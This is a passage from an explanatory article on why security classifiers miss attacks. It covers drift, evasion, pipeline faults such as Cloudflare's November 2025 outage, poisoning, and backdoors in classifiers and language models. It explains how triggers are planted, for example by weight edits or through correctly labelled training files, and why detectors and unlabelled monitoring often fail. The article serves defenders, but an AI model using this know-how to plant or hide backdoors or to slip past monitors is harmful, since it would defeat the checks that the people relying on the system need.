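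Different content for scanner and victim may be the clearest trace, but ordinary websites also vary their pages by country, language and device, and many block automated visitors to prevent copying. A fair comparison uses a scanner and an ordinary browser that visit at about the same time from the same country. If only the browser receives a page that asks for a bank password, an innocent explanation is hard to find. Chiba and colleagues note that widely available phishing kits, ready-made sets of fake pages and code, have cloaking built in. A miss caused by this cloaking is still due to evasion, but the kit maker may have planned it rather than the person who sent the email.

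### Evasion against an ageing classifier

Drift and evasion can affect the same item. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on Android malware, describes drift as at least partly intertwined with evasion, because malware developers keep changing their programs to avoid detection and to make them work better. An attacker may also design items so that a drift detector does not flag them as unusual.

An old classifier may also be easier to evade than a new one. Suppose that a new classifier flags emails scoring 0.80 or higher, and that a trick lowers a phishing email's score from 0.95 to 0.85. The classifier still catches it. Two years later, phishing has changed, and a similar email scores 0.88 without the trick and 0.78 with it. The classifier now misses the email if the attacker uses the trick, although neither the trick nor the classifier's age would have caused the miss alone.

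*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested whether ageing has this effect. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on Android apps from a single year between 2008 and 2020, then tested them on apps from the same year and from later years. Some classifiers used features that an app declares, such as the permissions it requests, and others used counts of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the app made while running. The researchers altered the test apps' features using gradients from a separate, simpler model, as an attacker without access to the real classifier might.

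Accuracy on the altered apps fell further below its same-year level as the gap between training and test year grew. The rank correlation between the gap and this loss was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or on an emulator (software that imitates a phone). Accuracy on unaltered apps fell as well, so the correlation alone does not show that evasion became easier. For classifiers that used system calls as features, the alterations reversed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct verdicts, so nearly all of their loss must have come from ordinary ageing.

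The alterations worked better on declared features, where they reversed about 18% to 22% of correct verdicts. But the median ratio of their success rate on later apps to that on same-year apps was about 1.0, so they typically worked no better on an old classifier than on a new one. In several combinations, however, especially for classifiers trained on the earliest years, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones, as one would expect if ageing had made the classifiers easier to evade.

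The researchers also retrained the classifiers each year on all earlier data, and the table compares the two approaches. "Accuracy lost" is how far accuracy on altered apps fell below its same-year level, in percentage points. "Verdicts reversed" is the share of correct verdicts that the alterations changed.

| Features and device | Accuracy lost, no retraining | Accuracy lost, yearly retraining | Verdicts reversed, no retraining | Verdicts reversed, yearly retraining |
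|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, emulator | 10.5 | 3.6 | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Declared, real phones | 9.6 | 1.4 | 18.2% | 23.6% |
| System calls, emulator | 18.0 | 22.7 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| System calls, real phones | 16.9 | 18.7 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy for declared features but made the loss slightly worse for system calls. It did not make the alterations less effective in any of the four cases.

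The researchers altered lists of numbers representing apps but never built the altered apps, so some of the alterations might be impossible in a real program. Their accuracy figures cover both harmless and malicious apps. They report an association between ageing and vulnerability, not proof that one causes the other. Still, a team that retrains after a miss like the one in the example should test the trick again on the new classifier. The email may now score above the threshold even though the trick lowers its score as much as before, and another email that starts with a lower score could still get through with the same trick.

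## What can go wrong inside the classifier and its pipeline?

A classifier can also miss attacks because something in the system is broken. Some faults appear after deployment, and these often leave a visible change in the records from that time. Others date from training and have affected every measurement of the classifier, including those the team uses as its baseline.

In the table below, the first five faults appear after deployment and the last four date from training.

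| Fault | What breaks | Which items get through | Which check finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data feed | A feature goes blank, stops updating or takes a default value | Attacks that the classifier recognised mainly by that feature | Each feed's last update and share of missing values |
| Feature mismatch | The live service computes a feature differently from the training code | Attacks of the affected type, such as one file format | The same raw items, run through both pieces of code |
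| Wrong threshold | The live t no longer suits the model's scores | Attacks that score just below the live threshold | The live setting against the tested one, and the number of alerts |
| Faulty update | A new model, file or program behaves unexpectedly | Anything that the new version handles worse | Known attacks, tested before release, and a log of all changes |
| Corrupted weights | Stored numbers in the model change | Anything from no attacks to all of them | A checksum of the weights |
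| Shortcut | The model relies on a cue that has little to do with malice | Attacks that carry the "harmless" cue | Test attacks chosen because they carry it |
| Wrong labels | Training data call some attacks harmless | Attacks like the mislabelled ones | Manual review of training labels |
| Poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training data | Attacks of the kind that the attacker chose | Records of where the training data came from |
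| Backdoor | The model contains a hidden rule tied to a trigger | Only attacks that contain the trigger | A search for triggers, which may fail |

### Lost and mismatched features

Some features come from outside the item, such as a website's age, which comes from a registration database. If the database stops responding, the feature extractor still has to put some number in x. If it enters 0 days, every website looks brand new and false alarms rise. If it enters an average age, such as eight years, every phishing site looks well established, and the classifier misses some of them without producing an error message.

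Suppose the model adds up the evidence from each feature on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, so that a score f corresponds to s = ln(f / (1 − f)). A threshold of 0.80 then corresponds to s = 1.39. A new website normally adds 1.2 to s, but adds nothing during the failure. An email that would have scored 0.90 has s = 1.00 instead of 2.20, so it scores 0.73 and passes. An email that would have scored 0.99 still scores 0.97 and is caught. The failure therefore lets through phishing emails that used new websites and would have scored between 0.80 and about 0.93. Because these misses look selective, an investigator could easily mistake them for the work of an attacker who had found a weakness.

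A blank feature is fairly easy to notice. A feed that has stopped updating but still returns values is harder to detect because those values look normal, so a team needs to record when each value last changed at its source.

A feature mismatch can arise when developers write the feature extractor twice, once to process a large archive for training and once to process live items quickly. Suppose the training code measures a website's age in days and the live code measures it in hours. A three-day-old phishing site then gets the value 72, and the model, whose weights have not changed since training, treats it like a site that is ten weeks old.

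The Sophos system that analysed Gzip archives as if they were PDFs had a mismatch of this kind. The model had learned from the contents of PDFs, but the live extractor supplied the contents of compressed archives. Only one malware family showed the problem clearly. A mismatch that affects one file in a thousand barely changes the average of any feature, so a team that watches only averages may not notice it. Running the same files through the training and live extractors and comparing the outputs is more sensitive and needs no labels. A mismatch that has existed since launch also causes no drop in performance, because the live classifier never achieved the recall measured in the laboratory.

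### Wrong thresholds and corrupted weights

A threshold can be wrong because someone entered the wrong value, or because the model changed and the threshold didn't. Suppose a team replaces its model f with a new model g = f², which ranks all emails in the same order but gives them lower scores. An email that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.72 and is no longer flagged at the old threshold of 0.80. Keeping that threshold has the same effect as raising it to about 0.89 on the old model. To keep flagging the same emails, the team should have lowered it to 0.64.

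Tests that measure only how well a model ranks items would show no loss here. But the number of alerts would fall, because the classifier now flags fewer phishing emails and fewer harmless ones. A team that sees only the drop in false alarms may think the new model is better.

Corrupted weights have less predictable effects. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits. Changing one of those bits can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may make every score meaningless. Changing another alters it by only about 0.00000006, too little to notice. Misses without an obvious breakdown come from damage between these extremes. A checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, reveals any accidental change if the team recorded the correct value at release. The check has to cover the copy in use, because weights can change in memory while the file on disk stays intact. It also can't detect weights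 that were already bad at release.

Someone who can edit a model's weights can make it respond to a chosen trigger while barely reducing its performance on ordinary inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US research programme called TrojAI, describes how Li and colleagues did this to two language models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. They used only 15 ordinary examples and altered versions of them, and the trigger's success rate in producing the desired output was often nearly 100%. Normal performance on a test set is therefore poor evidence that nobody has altered the weights. These edits were carefully calculated, so they don't show how often accidental corruption causes missed detections.

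### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

An update to another part of the system can also break a classifier. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions broke the bot detector at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and also filters email (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's detector uses a machine-learning model to score every web request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. A file lists the model's features. Every five minutes, a database query generates a new version of this file, which goes to all the machines in Cloudflare's network.

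At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables they could already access. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's column names without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the names from the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicate rows.

The software had reserved memory for at most 200 features and was using about 60, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so either the number of features more than tripled or the figures count different things. Cloudflare puts the start of the failures at 11:20 in the text of its account and at 11:28 in the timeline.

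The effect depended on the version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have seen many false positives, so a low score evidently means "probably a bot" on Cloudflare's scale.

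If higher scores had meant greater suspicion, as they do in the invented mail service, the same fault would have caused misses. With every score at zero, that service would miss all 1,000 phishing emails a day without showing an error page. The score that a broken classifier is set to return therefore determines whether the failure causes false alarms or missed detections.

The real incident reduced detection in a different product, Email Security. It temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation, which records how trustworthy senders' network addresses have been. Spam detection became less accurate, and some checks for newly registered domains did not trigger. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers but does not say how many emails the filter missed.

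Staff first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. The failures came and went, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, also happened to go down, and staff had a recent series of large attacks in mind. The failures were intermittent because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Once every part of the cluster was producing bad files, the failures became constant.

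An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team was not confident that the feature file was the cause until about 13:37. It stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had installed an earlier, working version everywhere by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

The five-minute cycle suggested that the cause was not an attacker, since it matched the schedule of an internal job. A list of recent changes would also have helped, but only if it included changes to the database. A log of model releases would not have helped, because nobody had changed the model. A simple check for duplicate feature names or a sudden jump in their number could also have stopped the bad file before it reached the network. Cloudflare has said it will check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

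### Learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that associates cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures are standing on grass. The classifier scores well on similar pictures but may fail on a cow on a beach.

Formal language can be a shortcut in phishing detection. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models, which means that they trained existing models further on a particular task. They used three collections of emails:

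- Enron, about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s, with formal language and business jargon. Spam makes up nearly half.
- SpamAssassin, about 6,600 emails in more varied styles, from technical mailing lists, newsletters and personal messages.
- A newer collection of over 18,600 phishing examples from around 2020.

Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, did best when trained on all three, with an F1 of 0.913 averaged over both classes. To see why it still made mistakes, Bobe and colleagues estimated how far each word pushed its verdict towards "spam" or "legitimate". In one miss, a newsletter from a security publication, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the verdict towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which pushed it towards "spam". From cases like this, they concluded that the model had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy. They attribute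 this to the Enron emails and say that the model fails when a phishing email sounds professional.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The example is a newsletter, which many recipients would not consider malicious. The researchers inspected examples by hand and describe the result as a snapshot, so nobody knows what share of the misses the shortcut explains. The model had also learned from the other two collections, so the link to Enron is an inference. A stronger test would give the model formal and informal versions of the same phishing emails and compare the scores.

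### Is a shortcut drift or an internal fault?

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 phishing emails that reach the invented mail service each day use formal language. The classifier catches only 10 of those but 940 of the other 960, so its recall is 95% and nobody suspects a problem. Two years later, 400 of the 1,000 use formal language. The classifier now misses about 312 phishing emails a day, and its recall has dropped to about 69%.

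An investigator who compares the two years will find drift, because the classifier itself has not changed. An investigator who tests the classifier on formal phishing will find that it caught only a quarter of such emails from the start. Recall would have stayed high if formal phishing had remained rare, or if the classifier had never relied on style, so the drift and the shortcut both caused the extra misses.

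Whether the shortcut counts as a defect depends on how it got into the training data. If almost no phishing anywhere was formal when the team collected its emails, the classifier learned a real pattern that later stopped holding, which is concept shift. If formal phishing was already common but the team's sample happened to contain none, the classifier was wrong from the start, and the defect is in the training.

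The phishing study looks more like the second case, in which the collection was too narrow. Much of the formality in the Enron collection arises because the legitimate mail came from the staff of one company, and legitimate mail elsewhere was less uniform even then. But the three collections also differ in age, so the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. Adding formal phishing to the training data would help either way, but if the collection was too narrow, the team should also find out which other kinds of email it lacked.

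### Wrong labels

If some attacks in the training data are labelled harmless, the classifier may learn to pass similar ones, even if most of those attacks are labelled correctly. Suppose that all fake-invoice emails have the same features and that 25% of those in the training data are labelled "harmless". A model that reproduces these proportions accurately will give every such email a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier will miss all of them.

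Scattered labelling errors do less harm because correct labels on similar emails outweigh them. Bobe and colleagues found an email labelled "legitimate" that was actually an advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune. Gemma still classified it as spam, even though the mislabelled email was apparently in its training data.

They also used Gemma to look for more wrong labels, by listing every email on which the model disagreed with the label and had a confidence above 91%:

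| Collection | Emails checked | Possible wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3,002 | 19 | 0.6% |
| Newer phishing collection | 18,634 | 4,038 | 21.7% |
| Enron | 33,107 | 5,777 | 17.4% |

When the model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that people still need to check these emails. Their account is inconsistent. They say that the newer collection contains only phishing, which would mean that the model classified 4,038 phishing emails as legitimate, but they also say that it predicted spam for all of the more than 9,800 emails on the list. If a team automatically changed its labels to match the model's predictions, it could relabel the attacks that its classifier misses as harmless and train the next version to miss them too.

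### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can cause such defects on purpose by poisoning the training data. The attacker may reach the data through a public collection, a supplier or an employee's account, or later through the items a team gathers for retraining. Some poisoning makes the classifier worse at recognising a whole kind of attack, which a test set may reveal if it contains enough examples of that kind.

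A backdoor is more selective because it affects only items that contain a secret trigger, such as a phrase, a pattern of bytes or an unusual combination of features. If one phishing email a day in the invented mail service contains the trigger, recall falls from 95% to no lower than 94.9%. An ordinary test set will probably contain no triggered items, so the classifier passes its tests.

TrojAI built backdoored classifiers for several security tasks, including detecting malicious PDFs, malicious Android apps and network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). For the PDF classifiers, the researchers placed the trigger in some of the harmless training files and left their labels unchanged, so the classifiers could learn to associate the trigger with harmless files. Checking the labels by hand would not have revealed the tampering, because the altered files were correctly labeled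 as harmless.

A single miss caused by a backdoor can look exactly like evasion. If an investigator removes an odd phrase from a missed email and the classifier then flags the email, the phrase may have exploited an ordinary weakness or triggered a planted rule. A backdoor becomes more likely if the same phrase makes the classifier pass many unrelated attacks but does not have this effect on a copy of the classifier from before the suspected tampering. Even then, the classifier may have learned the association by accident.

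### What TrojAI found about detection

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Starting in 2020, research teams wrote programs to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and NIST tested these detectors on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

Weight analysis checks for backdoors by looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender can compare them with similar models known to be clean or backdoored. It is much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are a tiny part of the weights.

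Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Neither approach transferred easily from one field to another. A detector that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and adapting it took significant work. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models used to develop them. Many were sensitive, for example, to how long the model had trained or to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

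How well a detector identifies backdoored models can depend heavily on the trigger. One evaluation of several existing detectors on Android malware classifiers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best detector reached 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

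A backdoor that works only some of the time can also be harder to find. Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on large language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors reduced the AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

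Detectors flagged some clean models as backdoored because the models had learned shortcuts that an attacker could exploit just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Finding a working trigger therefore reveals a real weakness, but showing that somebody planted it requires additional evidence, such as records of the training data.

Removing a backdoor is also unreliable. TrojAI scored methods of removal by

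fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × (C₁ / C₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the success rates of the trigger before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A method that cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.85. In one set of results for language models, with a general knowledge test as the measure of accuracy, the best method scored 0.52. According to Reese and colleagues, defenders cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

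TrojAI's researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and many of the early rounds used simple attacks. The results show how well detectors find known kinds of backdoor, but they are little evidence of how common backdoors are in the classifiers that security teams use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. If those assumptions hold, better backdoor detectors will not completely solve the problem.

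Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. A test T examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it reports a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

| P(T(h̃) = 1) − P(T(h) = 1) |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. No practical test would then report a backdoor noticeably more often in backdoored classifiers than in clean ones.

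The theorem has two versions. In the first, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Undetectable backdoors then exist for every training procedure, provided that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Under this version, someone who examined the model's internals might still find the backdoor.

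In the second version, the tester sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can still be undetectable in models based on random Fourier features, where the first layer is random and only the final layer learns from data. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve certain geometric problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They proved a similar result for another simple network with a random first layer, under a different assumption.

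Both versions also assume that the attacker trains the model or controls part of its training. For the models with random features, the attacker only needs to control the random numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data. A bank that orders a classifier from an outside company could be exposed to such an attack, but a team that trains its own classifier and generates its own random numbers is not, unless someone has tampered with its systems.

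The theorem does not apply to every backdoor, and TrojAI's detectors did find many. Most neural networks adjust all their layers during training, so the second version does not directly apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) add in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the hardness assumption concerns problems as they grow, not any particular model size, and that repeated use of a backdoor might leave a pattern in the input logs.

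One alternative to testing the finished model is to verify how the supplier trained it, including the source of its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this feasible in principle if the supplier provides only computing power, but much harder if it also decides how to train the model. Another alternative is to average the classifier's verdicts over slightly altered copies of each input. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

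Backdoors that enter a model only through its training labels are easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a training procedure can install a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender can use the same procedure to learn the rule. A defender with full access to the model, knowledge of the training procedure and as many suitable examples as the attacker used could therefore rerun it to reconstruct the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not recover.

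Kaneko's result does not contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through other routes, such as the random numbers. It may not cover TrojAI's PDF classifiers either, because their labels were correct and the altered files carried the information about the trigger. Where it does apply, the main obstacle is the number of examples needed. If the attacker used 500 labelled emails, a defender may need as many, with and without the trigger. An investigator usually starts with one missed email and does not know whether anything in it is a trigger.

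## Why can inputs and outputs alone not reveal the cause?

An investigator looking into a missed email usually has the system's logs, which record each input and its score. In passive input-output monitoring, a team has only these logs, with no true labels, no access to the model's internals and no reference copy (a stored earlier version of the system whose performance was measured). The team can often tell that something has changed, but it cannot in general tell whether drift, evasion or an internal fault caused a miss, because all three can leave exactly the same log.

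### Three histories of one email

Suppose the log contains a fake invoice whose only link is inside a picture. It scored 0.77 against a threshold of 0.80, so it passed. At least three histories fit:

- Drift: a popular invoicing service began to send its invoices as pictures last spring. The criminals copied the new design to look like the service and never thought about filters.
- Evasion: the criminals tried several versions and found that emails with the link in a picture got through.
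- Internal fault: the mail service normally runs a program that reads links in pictures. The program stopped working on Monday, and since then the feature extractor has treated every picture as blank.

Drift and evasion differ in how an email came to look as it does, but the email does not contain that history. The two can therefore produce the same input and the same score.

Drift and an internal fault differ in how a working system would have scored the email. If the picture reader has failed, a working system would have found the link and scored the email at, say, 0.90. If the design of invoices has changed, the system is working as built, and 0.77 is its normal score for such an email. The log contains only the actual score, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

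Bayes' rule makes the claim exact. Let L be everything in the log. Then

P(drift | L) / P(evasion | L) = P(drift) / P(evasion) × P(L | drift) / P(L | evasion)

If the log is equally probable under both causes, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, and reading the log doesn't change the odds. A team that thought drift was three times as likely as evasion should still think so. A longer log doesn't help if it is also equally probable under both causes.

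No rule can always identify the right cause from a log of inputs and outputs, but logs are still useful because some are much more probable under one cause than under the others. If every score suddenly drops to zero, as happened on part of Cloudflare's network in November 2025, an internal fault is by far the most likely explanation. If two identical copies of a newsletter score 0.10 on Monday and 0.60 on Tuesday, either the system or some outside data that it uses has changed, although the change may be a planned update.

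The problem gets worse if the team stores only the features x and not the raw emails r. A fault in the feature extractor then looks like a change in the data. If a broken registration feed lists every website as eight years old, the logged features are the same as if every website really were eight years old. With the raw emails, the team could at least look up the true ages.

### A drop of 250 alerts

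On an average day, the invented mail service raises 1,949 alerts. If recall falls from 95% to 70%, the classifier catches 700 phishing emails instead of 950, and the number of alerts falls to 1,699. Several other events would have the same effect:

| What happened | Phishing emails | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 999 | 1,949 |
| Drift cut recall to 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 999 | 1,699 |
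| Evasion cut recall to 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 999 | 1,699 |
| A fault cut recall to 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 999 | 1,699 |
| Criminals sent less phishing | 737 | 700 | 37 | 999 | 1,699 |
| False-positive rate fell to 0.075% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 749 | 1,699 |

A team that watches the number of alerts sees the same drop in the last five rows, although misses range from 37 to 300 and the drop in the last two rows is good news. Watching the number of unflagged messages instead would not help much, because when recall falls to 70%, it rises by only 0.025%, from 998,051 to 998,301.

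Chance variation in the number of alerts may hide a smaller loss. If recall falls to 90%, the service loses 50 alerts a day. If messages arrive independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the daily alert count is about the square root of 1,949, or 44. Chance alone would then produce a drop of at least 50 on about one day in eight.

Over a week, the loss adds up to 350 alerts and the standard deviation grows to about 117, so the drop is harder to dismiss as chance. (Real mail varies more than this because of weekends and large campaigns.) More data make the team surer that alerts have fallen, but don't help it choose among the last five rows of the table.

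### Has performance fallen at all?

A team has to know that recall fell before it can ask why. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, identifies detecting performance loss as one of the most common aims of monitoring, but this is hard without labels.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked when a team could still estimate accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, on new data without its labels. They assumed that the team has perfect knowledge of the classifier, the distribution p_s(x, y) of features and labels in the original data, and the distribution p_t(x) of features in the new data. Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) uniquely determine p_t(y | x), the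 chance that a new item with given features is malicious.

An example with only two kinds of email shows why. Suppose the link is either in a picture or in the text, and the classifier flags every email with a picture link and passes the rest. It had an accuracy of 80% and a recall of 90% on a labelled test set of 1,000 emails. In the new mail, 360 of every 1,000 emails have a picture link, and nobody has labelled any of them. The table compares two explanations:

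| | Test set | New mail if label shift | New mail if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture link, phishing (caught) | 450 | 90 | 270 |
| Picture link, harmless (false alarm) | 150 | 270 | 90 |
| Text link, phishing (missed) | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Text link, harmless (passed) | 350 | 630 | 560 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 77% |

With label shift, 90% of phishing emails and 30% of harmless ones still have picture links, as in the test set. With covariate shift, 75% of emails with picture links and 12.5% of those with text links are still phishing. The classifier flags 360 of 1,000 emails in both cases, but it misses 10 phishing emails under label shift and 80 under covariate shift. Under covariate shift, accuracy rises while recall falls.

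If the team knew which kind of shift had occurred, it could calculate the right column from the test set and the 360, but it can't learn this from the unlabelled mail. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with continuous features and claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier. That claim is slightly too strong. If the classifier in the table had been wrong about exactly 20% of each class in the test set, its error rate would be 20% under both kinds of shift. The proposition still holds, because one classifier with two possible error rates is enough to prove it.

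No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore works for every kind of shift, though some work well on many. Garg and colleagues propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the test set. The share of new items above that threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new data. On a range of image and text collections, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

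Security classifiers are a difficult case for this method because attackers influence the shift. An evasive email that the classifier confidently labels harmless would raise the estimated accuracy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) identifies both adversarial inputs and label shift as sources of misleading confidence, so a confident mistake doesn't show which one caused it.

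Proposition 1 is about whether performance fell, which has to be established before asking why. Suppose someone labelled all of the mail service's messages correctly and recall was 70%. The difficulty that Garg and colleagues describe would be gone, but drift, evasion and an internal fault would each still explain the 250 extra misses. Their analysis also treats the classifier as fixed, so it leaves out faults that appear after deployment.

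### The population stability index

Teams often reduce a change in inputs or scores to one number. A common choice, widely used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the values into groups and compares the share of items in each group with the share in an earlier period. If r_b is the earlier share in group b and c_b is the current share, then

PSI = Σ_b (c_b − r_b) · ln(c_b / r_b)

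The index is 0 if no share has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, calls a change significant above 0.2. These limits are rules of thumb. According to the review, the right critical value depends on the sample size and the number of groups, and the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other.

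The mail service can serve as a small case with two groups, flagged and unflagged. Consider only phishing emails first. When recall falls from 95% to 70%, the index is

(0.70 − 0.95) · ln(0.70 / 0.95) + (0.30 − 0.05) · ln(0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 0.08 + 0.45 ≈ 0.52

which is a substantial change by either rule. But the team cannot calculate this figure without labels, because it doesn't know which unflagged emails are phishing. It can only calculate the index for all mail, of which it used to flag 0.1949% and now flags 0.1699%. That index is about 0.00003, which anybody would read as no change. Dividing the scores into more groups might help somewhat, but phishing would still make up only a thousandth of the mail.

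Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, report that feature-space evasion with a 72% success rate moved the index to 0.51. They calculated the index from malware scores alone, so including ordinary traffic would dilute the change, as harmless mail does in the example.

A high index does not identify a cause either. It would rise if a large new customer brought in millions of unusual but harmless newsletters. It also does not show the direction of the change, because swapping the two periods gives the same result. A classifier whose recall rose from 70% to 95% would get the same 0.52 on phishing emails as one whose recall fell from 95% to 70%.

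More elaborate statistical tests can also detect a change without identifying its cause. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment that applied the same tests to three kinds of change in a set of images: images that were rotated, shifted or zoomed, images with adversarial alterations, and missing classes of image. Each test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Any of the three changes can produce a low p-value. Adversarial alterations were the hardest to detect when only a small share of the images had changed, which is a problem for a security team if attackers send only one email in a thousand.

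*USAD* (2026) presents a test that detects attacks by comparing a batch of new items with a clean reference set and looking for patterns of uncertainty typical of adversarial inputs. The test needs the classifier's internal features, so it goes beyond passive monitoring. Even so, the paper describes its measures as "not formally specific to adversarial attacks", because a harmless shift that alters the same quantities could also trigger the test. In one experiment, a harmless shift was easy to tell from an attack. But the test needs much larger batches to be reliable when attacks make up a very small share of the batch.

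### Alarms with few labels or none

A team may not need to know the cause before it acts. If it learns quickly that performance has fallen, it could switch to a backup filter and investigate afterwards. Two recent methods offer this kind of early warning.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, which needs no labels after deployment. It compares many versions of a classifier that fit the training data about equally well. If two versions disagree about whether an email is malicious, one of them must be wrong, and it may be the one in use. D3M works in three steps:

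1. The team trains a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. On a batch of familiar items, D3M measures how often each version disagrees with the main classifier and records the highest rate. Repeating this on many batches gives a range of normal values.
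3. D3M does the same on a batch of new, unlabelled items. It raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule connecting items to labels has not changed, which excludes concept shift, as in the earlier file-sharing example. Under this assumption, if the classifier's error rate rises and the true rule is among the possible versions of the classifier, some version that fits the old data must disagree with the original more than before.

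The reverse claim, that more disagreement implies more errors, is less secure. Nguyen and colleagues also assume a limit κ on how much the shift can change the probability of any set of items. They argue that the claim holds if disagreement has risen by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error rate on familiar data. But the items on which two versions disagree are themselves a set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ and the condition cannot be met. The evidence that D3M's alarms indicate a loss of performance is therefore mainly experimental.

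That evidence is fairly good for medical and image data. The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where the classifier was known to perform worse than before, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. With batches of 50 items, D3M detected the decline 69% of the time on heart disease records from other hospitals, 74% on a new set of everyday photographs, and 99% on tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the detection rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between runs. In another test, on hospital records from several years, performance barely changed and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

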